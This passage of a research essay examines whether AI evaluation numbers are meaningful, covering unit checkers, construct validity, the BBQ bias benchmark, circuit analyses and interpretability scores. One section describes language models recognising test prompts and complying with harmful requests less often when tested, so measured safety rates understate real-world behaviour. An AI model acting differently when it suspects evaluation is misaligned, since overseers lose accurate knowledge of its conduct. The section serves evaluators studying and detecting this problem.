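their tool suggests labelling the acceleration *a*, the initial speed *v*₀ and the height *x*. It then infers that *t* is in seconds and *x*₀ in metres.

Machine-learning models can also propose labels, using much the same clues as people do. Participants in Ore and colleagues' experiment explained most of their answers by variable names, sometimes combined with reasoning about the arithmetic. Language models can read names, comments and documentation much faster, so they could greatly reduce the 136 seconds. But the accuracy of individual labels is a poor guide to whether a whole program will pass. *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types that Type Check?* makes this argument about models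 that add types to existing code. If a program needs 20 labels and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 12%.

Some tests also make automatic labelling look better than it is. Karimipour, Arvan and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Evaluating Nullability Inference Tools*, studied tools that label which variables in a Java program may be empty. Researchers had tested such tools by erasing developers' labels and counting how many the tool restored. But developers often change their code to pass the checker while adding labels, so a tool can restore those labels more easily than it can label code that never had any.

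For AI measurements, a language model could find the number of attempts in a log or a description of the judge in a paper. It could also suggest that ratings from 1 to 5 are ordinal. But it can't determine from the code whether the gaps between the ratings are equal.

### Why most programmers do without unit checkers

Of the 213 robotics systems that Ore and colleagues examined, three used a library that checks units and none used a language with built-in unit checks. Scientists commonly check units with pen and paper, but Danish and colleagues report that automatic checking remains rare in scientific computing. They suggest that one reason may be the work of labelling existing programs.

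In *Lack of Adoption of Units of Measurement Libraries* (2020), Salah and McKeever estimate that there are about 3,700 working unit libraries. They interviewed three developers and a scientist and surveyed 91 practitioners from online forums. The reasons for not using the libraries included not knowing about them, development processes that leave out unit information, and concerns about speed. McKeever, Bennich-Bjorkman and Salah, in *Unit of measurement libraries, their popularity and suitability*, add that the libraries are cumbersome in practice.

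Speed can't fully explain why programmers don't use unit checks more, since the checks in F# add no running time and Ore and colleagues saw no sign that programmers had widely adopted them. Awareness and convenience probably matter more, although the surveys described here don't rank the reasons. McKeever and colleagues expect use to remain limited unless units become part of the programming language or the editor. By the same reasoning, people would be more likely to use a measurement checker built into an evaluation framework they already use than one offered as a separate library.

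People who evaluate AI systems report similar obstacles. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) draws on interviews with practitioners who measure harms such as stereotyping in language-model systems. The practitioners often didn't use published measurement instruments, even ones they thought might be useful. Some built their own because they had no time to look for existing ones. One practitioner's organisation preferred a small set of test cases that a system must pass before release, as in software engineering. A library that refuses invalid comparisons could suit that organisation if it ran as one of those tests.

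### Alarms that nobody acts on

People may install a checker without acting on what it finds. Python lets programmers add type labels but ignores them when it runs a program, so code with type errors can still work. It Will Never Work in Theory's *Python 3 Types in the Wild* (2022) discusses research by Rak-amnouykit and colleagues, in which the type checker MyPy accepted only 15% of 2,678 code repositories. This shows that large amounts of code stay in use without passing an optional check. It doesn't prove that developers ignored MyPy's warnings, because many may never have run it and some of the reported errors may be false alarms.

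False alarms give people a good reason to ignore them. In the robotics study, about four in ten low-confidence alarms were real inconsistencies, and some of those were harmless. One researcher surveyed by Ore and colleagues feared that the tool would get stuck on "hacks that actually are workable solutions". About one in eight of the high-confidence alarms was also false. These false alarms support the proposed library's rule of refusing only when it has established a dependence.

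People override checks even when they believe in them. The designers of the graphics language Gator used unchecked casts in two of their own test programs. The orbiter's navigators had no automatic check to override, but they had a correct warning in the anomalous data, and they handled it informally for five months.

When a library refuses a question and suggests a replacement, the suggestion can mislead the user. In a controlled study of automated program repair, 40 developers debugged Java programs, sometimes with a suggested fix. Correct suggestions raised the odds of success by 14,000%. Deceptive suggestions, which passed all the available tests but didn't do what the program was supposed to do, lowered the odds by 65%.

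A well-posed replacement question could mislead in a similar way, because it can pass the library's checks without being the question the user needs answered. In the invented session with models A and B, the library offered a comparison of attack success rates for a single attempt. That comparison would be valid, but it would not help a researcher who wanted to know how the models withstand a persistent attacker. The library should therefore also state what data would answer the original question, in this case 20 attempts per prompt against model B.

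### From physical units to AI metrics

The evidence from physical units applies best to choices that have a definite right answer and that software can record, such as the number of attempts, the judge's version, the tokenizer and how a loader processed a model's weights. Comparing labels for these choices is much like comparing pound-seconds with newton-seconds. The evidence also somewhat supports a register of permitted changes of basis, since experts can derive and test its entries.

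It is a weaker guide for scale types and for deciding which details make two benchmark procedures the same. Ore and colleagues could mark an answer wrong because a torque has a known unit. But two competent evaluators may disagree about whether the gaps between ratings are equal, and there is no known correct answer to check against. An experiment could measure how often evaluators agree, but agreement wouldn't show that they were right.

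We also can't infer from the robotics figures how often AI reports compare incompatible numbers. Physical errors may be easier to discover. A drone with a unit error may crash, whereas an invalid comparison of two attack success rates can remain in a report with no visible consequence. Checking AI reports before publication could therefore be more valuable, but the benefits would be harder to measure.

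Ore and colleagues planned to insert errors into programs to find out how many their tool missed. Researchers could also insert errors into evaluation logs, for example by pairing results with different numbers of attempts or different judges. They could then ask evaluators to compare the systems, giving some evaluators plain numbers, some a warning and some a refusal with a suggested repair. Recording wrong conclusions, overrides and time spent would show whether refusing works better than warning. Including valid comparisons that look suspicious would show how often the library wrongly warns or refuses.

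## What can a well-posed measurement still get wrong?

A library that caught every mismatched comparison in an evaluation log would still accept some false claims. A claim about a measurement is meaningful only if every admissible transformation leaves its truth or falsity unchanged, and a false claim can meet that condition. The number may also measure something other than the property it is named after.

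A well-posed measurement can still lack construct validity, which is psychologists' term for the degree to which a measure captures the property it is named after. For example, a child's foot length passes every check on units and scale types but is useless as an arithmetic test. It does correlate with arithmetic scores across a primary school, but only because older children have longer feet and know more arithmetic. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* adopts a strict definition from Denny Borsboom, under which a test is valid for a property only if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Foot length fails the second condition because knowing more arithmetic doesn't make a child's feet longer.

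The same chapter describes a coding benchmark whose questions come from a popular tutorial site. Repeated runs give nearly the same ranking, and the benchmark passes every numerical check. But the best models are those that trained on the site, so the benchmark measures how well they memorised the site's solutions.

### What 445 benchmarks set out to measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Twenty-nine experts recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure and how its designers supported the claim that it measured that.

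The designers defined the property in 78.2% of the articles, and the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested. Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) gave any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Without a significance test, readers can mistake luck for progress. Suppose two models score 80% and 84% on separate random samples of 200 questions. The standard error of the difference is about 3.8 points, so the 4-point gap could easily be due to chance. Software can calculate the standard error and detect an empty definition field, but it can't determine whether a definition of "harmlessness" is a good one.

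The percentages are approximate because the reviewers had to make judgements. When two of them read the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A contested definition isn't necessarily a fault, since some properties have several reasonable definitions.

A clear definition doesn't guarantee suitable questions. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how the model will handle larger numbers.

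### A bias benchmark that tracks reasoning

BBQ is a benchmark for social bias. In one of its questions, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The options are "Not answerable", "John" and "Maria", and the first is correct because the passage doesn't establish who is strong.

A model can answer a question like this correctly by detecting that information is missing, regardless of any stereotypes about men and women it has learned. Suppose it detects this on a share *r* of such questions and follows the stereotype in a share *b* of its other answers. Its accuracy is then *r*, whatever the value of *b*.

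| Model | Notices the missing information (*r*) | Other answers that follow the stereotype (*b*) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Y | 60% | 50% | 60% |

Judged by accuracy, X looks much less biased than Y, although X chooses the stereotype every time it names someone and Y chooses at random. X gives fewer stereotyped answers in total (5% against 20%), but its bias could reappear in any task that requires it to name a person. Accuracy is one count divided by another, so changes of scale don't affect it and a library would report it without raising an error.

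Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found evidence of this problem in real scores. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks with unusable rankings, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Benchmarks for the same property should rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different properties do. But BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ also has a bias score, but developers more often report accuracy, which is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

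The non-profit institute Ai2 got the same result by another method. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, from September 2026, used the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions to estimate the abilities behind them, without being told which benchmark belonged to which category. Two main dimensions emerged, which Ai2 identified as safety and general reasoning, and BBQ aligned much more with reasoning. (The direction of each dimension is arbitrary. In one run, lower numbers on the safety axis meant safer models.)

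Neither result proves that BBQ measures only reasoning. Desai and colleagues didn't remove the effect of general ability, which may raise scores on many benchmarks at once, just as children's feet and arithmetic skills both grow with age. Ai2 adds that a benchmark isn't necessarily flawed if its score mixes several abilities. But the BBQ questions suggest why reasoning would matter, which makes the correlation more convincing.

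The comparison also needs a trustworthy set of bias benchmarks, and many safety benchmarks with the same label ranked models in nearly unrelated or opposite orders. Some of them may be poor, or "bias" may cover several unrelated properties. A benchmark's format, meaning how it collects and scores answers, matters too. In a joint analysis, a shared format predicted similar rankings more strongly than a shared property did (coefficients of 0.28 and 0.14). Two refusal benchmarks may therefore agree partly because both use a language model as judge.

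### Reasonable analyses with opposite conclusions

In interpretability, researchers can name the basis and still reach conclusions that depend on other choices. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested this for circuits, which are subsets of the connections between a model's attention heads and MLPs that researchers take to explain a behaviour. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic, and circuits are an obvious source of evidence. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file the same statement of that logic.

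The model was the smallest GPT-2, and the behaviour was completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices:

- the method for finding the circuit
- the way of ablating connections
- the altered text that supplies replacement activations
- the metric for judging a circuit
- the threshold that determines its size
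- the wording of the prompts
- the random seed, which selected the prompts

Every option came from published software. One search method crashed on the software's own standard task, which left 15,840 combinations. About half of these found no circuit that met the threshold, and 7,561 produced one.

A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers it mainly used (early, middle or late) and how large it was. Nine different statements resulted. A flip occurs when two analyses produce different statements, so the flip rate is

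*F* = 1 − Σ *n*(*n* − 1) / (*N*(*N* − 1)),

where *N* is the number of analyses and the sum runs over the statements, each of which *n* analyses produced. If three of four analyses point to early layers and one to late layers, three of the six possible pairs differ and *F* is 0.5.

Mahale measured a flip rate of 0.73. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, described a large circuit mainly in early layers. The next most common, from 28%, described a small circuit mainly in late layers. Fixing the metric helped most, but lowered the flip rate by only 0.14, to 0.59. Fixing any other single choice lowered it by about 0.03 at most.

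Much of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which varied from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of equal size, the overall flip rate was 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits, so the search methods do better than chance. But the 0.27 includes 2,692 analyses that used circuits of 5,000 or more connections and all produced the same statement. Among smaller circuits of equal size, the rate ranged from 0.34 to 0.58.

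The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its connections, and two circuits agreed on which prompts they got right barely more often than chance. This is evidence against the circuits being different descriptions of a single mechanism. Whether larger models or other tasks would give similar results is still unknown.

A library could label each circuit with its seven settings and return the verdict "relative to a named choice". That verdict would be correct, but readers would not learn that another reasonable choice reverses the conclusion. Mahale proposes that analysts list all defensible settings in advance and report how many lead to the same conclusion. Even the loosest standard in the study required 80% agreement, about twice what the circuits achieved. People have to decide which settings are defensible before software can run the analyses.

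Choosing a more accurate model may not make its explanations more stable. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025) found no association between accuracy and the stability of explanations in models of tabular data.

### Unreliable scores for explanations

Sparse autoencoders produce too many features for people to read, so researchers often have one language model explain each feature and another score the explanation. A study by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a feature keeps its score when an incidental part of this process changes. They used four kinds of score:

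- *Simulation* asks the scoring model to predict the feature's activation on every token.
- *Detection* asks it which texts activate the feature.
- *Fuzzing* asks it whether marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature.
- *Purity* measures whether the feature's strongest activations occur only on the concept in the explanation.

The table gives the intraclass correlation, the share of variance in the scores that comes from stable differences between features. Values below 0.5 count as poor. In each cell, the first value is for the small model Pythia-160M and the second is for the larger Apertus-8B. Estimates slightly below zero mean that the study detected no stable differences.

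| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of example texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Model that writes the explanation | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

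Rewording an explanation had little effect on any score except fuzzing, but drawing new example texts from the same collection made nearly all the scores unreliable. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best-explained features in one sample overlapped with the ten best-explained in another about as often as expected by chance, or less. A researcher who picks the best-explained features for closer study may therefore be picking them almost at random.

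Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four text collections, which hid the rises and falls in individual features' scores. The design of the autoencoder never accounted for more than 11% of the variance, so a difference between two designs measured on one sample can easily come from the sample rather than the designs.

Averaging repeated samples can help if there is a stable difference to find. If one sample has a reliability of ρ, the average of *k* samples has a reliability of *k*ρ / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). For Pythia's detection score, with ρ = 0.18, reaching 0.75 would take 14 samples. For simulation, the estimate of ρ is below zero, so there is no reason to expect that any number of samples would be enough.

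Differences between text collections are harder to interpret, because a feature that responds only to computer code should score differently on Wikipedia than on code. But scores also differed between two collections of general web text, and specialisation is unlikely to explain that difference.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose an automated check that repeats the scoring under several conditions. The check passes if the intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the top features overlap at least twice as much as chance would predict. They stress that passing doesn't guarantee validity.

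### Trying an instrument on known cases

*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) recommends checking that an instrument can detect a known signal planted in a model's activations before using it to conclude that a signal is absent. The paper documents six cases in which a faulty instrument returned a plausible number instead of an error.

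One instrument was meant to test whether the direction for refusing a request in OLMo 3, an open language model, lies within a three-dimensional subspace of moral concepts. It measured how much of a direction's length falls inside the subspace. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson left out one moral direction at a time and measured it against a subspace built from the others. These directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile of 0.56 for random directions with the same covariance as the activations. Since the instrument couldn't distinguish known moral directions from chance, a low score for refusal would not have been evidence that refusal is unrelated to moral concepts.

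The instrument failed because the activations at that token position vary in only about 15 effective dimensions. A random direction there has about √(3/14.7) = 0.45 of its length in a three-dimensional subspace. If the activations varied equally in 4,096 dimensions, the figure would be 0.03, so a score of 0.40 would be striking.

Reblitz-Richardson now requires every direction to be stored with its effective number of dimensions, and uses that number to flag positions where this instrument is likely to fail. This resembles the labels in the proposed library. But the flag can be wrong. At one position in another model, GPT-OSS-20B, the number of dimensions was low but the known positives scored 0.53, above the chance threshold of 0.48. Researchers should therefore use the positive control, rather than the flag, to judge whether the instrument works at a given position.

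A second instrument split the model's refusal signal into contributions from its components. The contributions should have added up to the whole signal, but they came to 3.05 times the signal because the calculation skipped a normalisation that OLMo 3 applies after each block. The automatic check accepted this result because it only required a total of at least 0.90 times the signal. The corrected calculation gives 0.9999, and the check now also rejects totals above 1.10.

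Reblitz-Richardson also found an error in one of their own published papers. The paper had reported that late layers were far more fragile than early ones, because a measure differed between them by a factor of 7 to 15. Adjusting for the size of each layer's activations reduced the factor to about 2. A check for basis dependence might not have caught the error. If the measure grows in proportion to the residual stream, the permitted rescaling multiplies it by the same amount in every layer, so the ratio is invariant. The ratio is a real property of the model, but it mostly reflects how large the activations are.

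The calibration procedure missed this error, which was found in a fresh reading of the paper. All six cases come from one research programme, whose researchers can list only the failures they noticed, so we don't know how many the procedure misses.

### Models that recognise a test

A safety evaluation can also be well designed for its prompts but still fail to predict how a model behaves in use. Language models can sometimes detect that a prompt is a test, for example because the scenario is artificial, and may then behave differently.

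Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests when it recognises a test and with 20% otherwise. If it recognises 90% of an evaluator's prompts, the measured rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

If it mistakes only 5% of real requests for tests, the rate in use is

0.05 × 2% + 0.95 × 20% = 19.1%.

The score can be a fifth of the true value even when the log contains the correct prompt set, number of attempts, judge and model version. Adding more prompts of the same kind would only make the 3.8% estimate more precise.

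Evaluators can check for this problem by comparing how the model behaves on test prompts and on similar requests from real users. They can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. No label can rule the problem out, because the missing condition is what the model infers from the prompt.

Scores can fail to carry over simply because evaluators usually send their questions through an API, a direct connection for programs, while most people use a chatbot whose operator may have added instructions or tools. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reports this problem, and its tests include 200 questions from BBQ. A library could make the interface part of the procedure and refuse to apply an API score to the chatbot without further evidence.

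### What software can flag

Automatic flags are most useful when they direct experts to a likely fault. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong et al.) flags questions with unusual statistics, such as ones that strong models get wrong and weak models get right. Experts found real problems, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous wording, in up to 84% of the flagged questions. At least 16% of the flags were therefore false alarms, which is acceptable if a person reviews each flag but not if software deletes the flagged questions.

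| Fault | What software could flag | What people must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined property | an empty definition field | whether the definition is adequate |
| Wrong property | stronger correlations with benchmarks for another property | what explains the correlations |
| Conclusion that depends on the analysis | different conclusions under listed settings | which settings are defensible |
| Unreliable score | disagreement between repeated runs | how much reliability the decision requires |
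| Instrument that can't detect its target | known positives that score no better than chance | what counts as a known positive |
| Model that recognises tests | different behaviour on test prompts and real requests | whether the two sets of requests are comparable |

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* similarly distinguishes reliability, which excellent tools can measure and improve, from validity, which requires knowledge of the subject that no statistical procedure can supply.

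### Does approval lend false authority?

A reader who sees the word "invariant" beside a BBQ score may assume that someone has verified that the score measures bias. Seeing the library refuse bad numbers could make readers trust the others more. Developers could also advertise that their results passed the library's checks. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 100 studies, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) argue that people already trust such numbers too much and note that benchmarks are becoming more prominent in regulation.

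The check is still useful because it leaves less to argue about. Without it, someone who doubts that model A is less biased than model B has to ask whether the two scores came from the same questions, grading rules and setup. If the library has confirmed this, they can move on to whether the questions measure bias. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask what a developer claims, what the developer tested, and whether the two match. A library can document in detail what was tested, which makes a mismatch easier to spot.

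Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, points out that a model that finds errors planted in published biology protocols may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed. The evaluation result is still useful, and stating its limits shows evaluators which test to run next.

This reply is convincing for readers who go on to ask what the score measures. The worry is about readers who stop at the verdict, and nobody seems to have tested how many would. One reason to take the worry seriously is that programmers did worse after receiving fixes that had passed every available test.

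Careful wording of the verdict could reduce the risk. The library should avoid words such as "valid" and "approved", and should print both what it has established and what it has not: "95% accuracy on BBQ; same procedure for both models; no evidence on record that this score measures bias." A person would have to supply that evidence and sign it. If the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed are typical, about 47% would carry such a warning.
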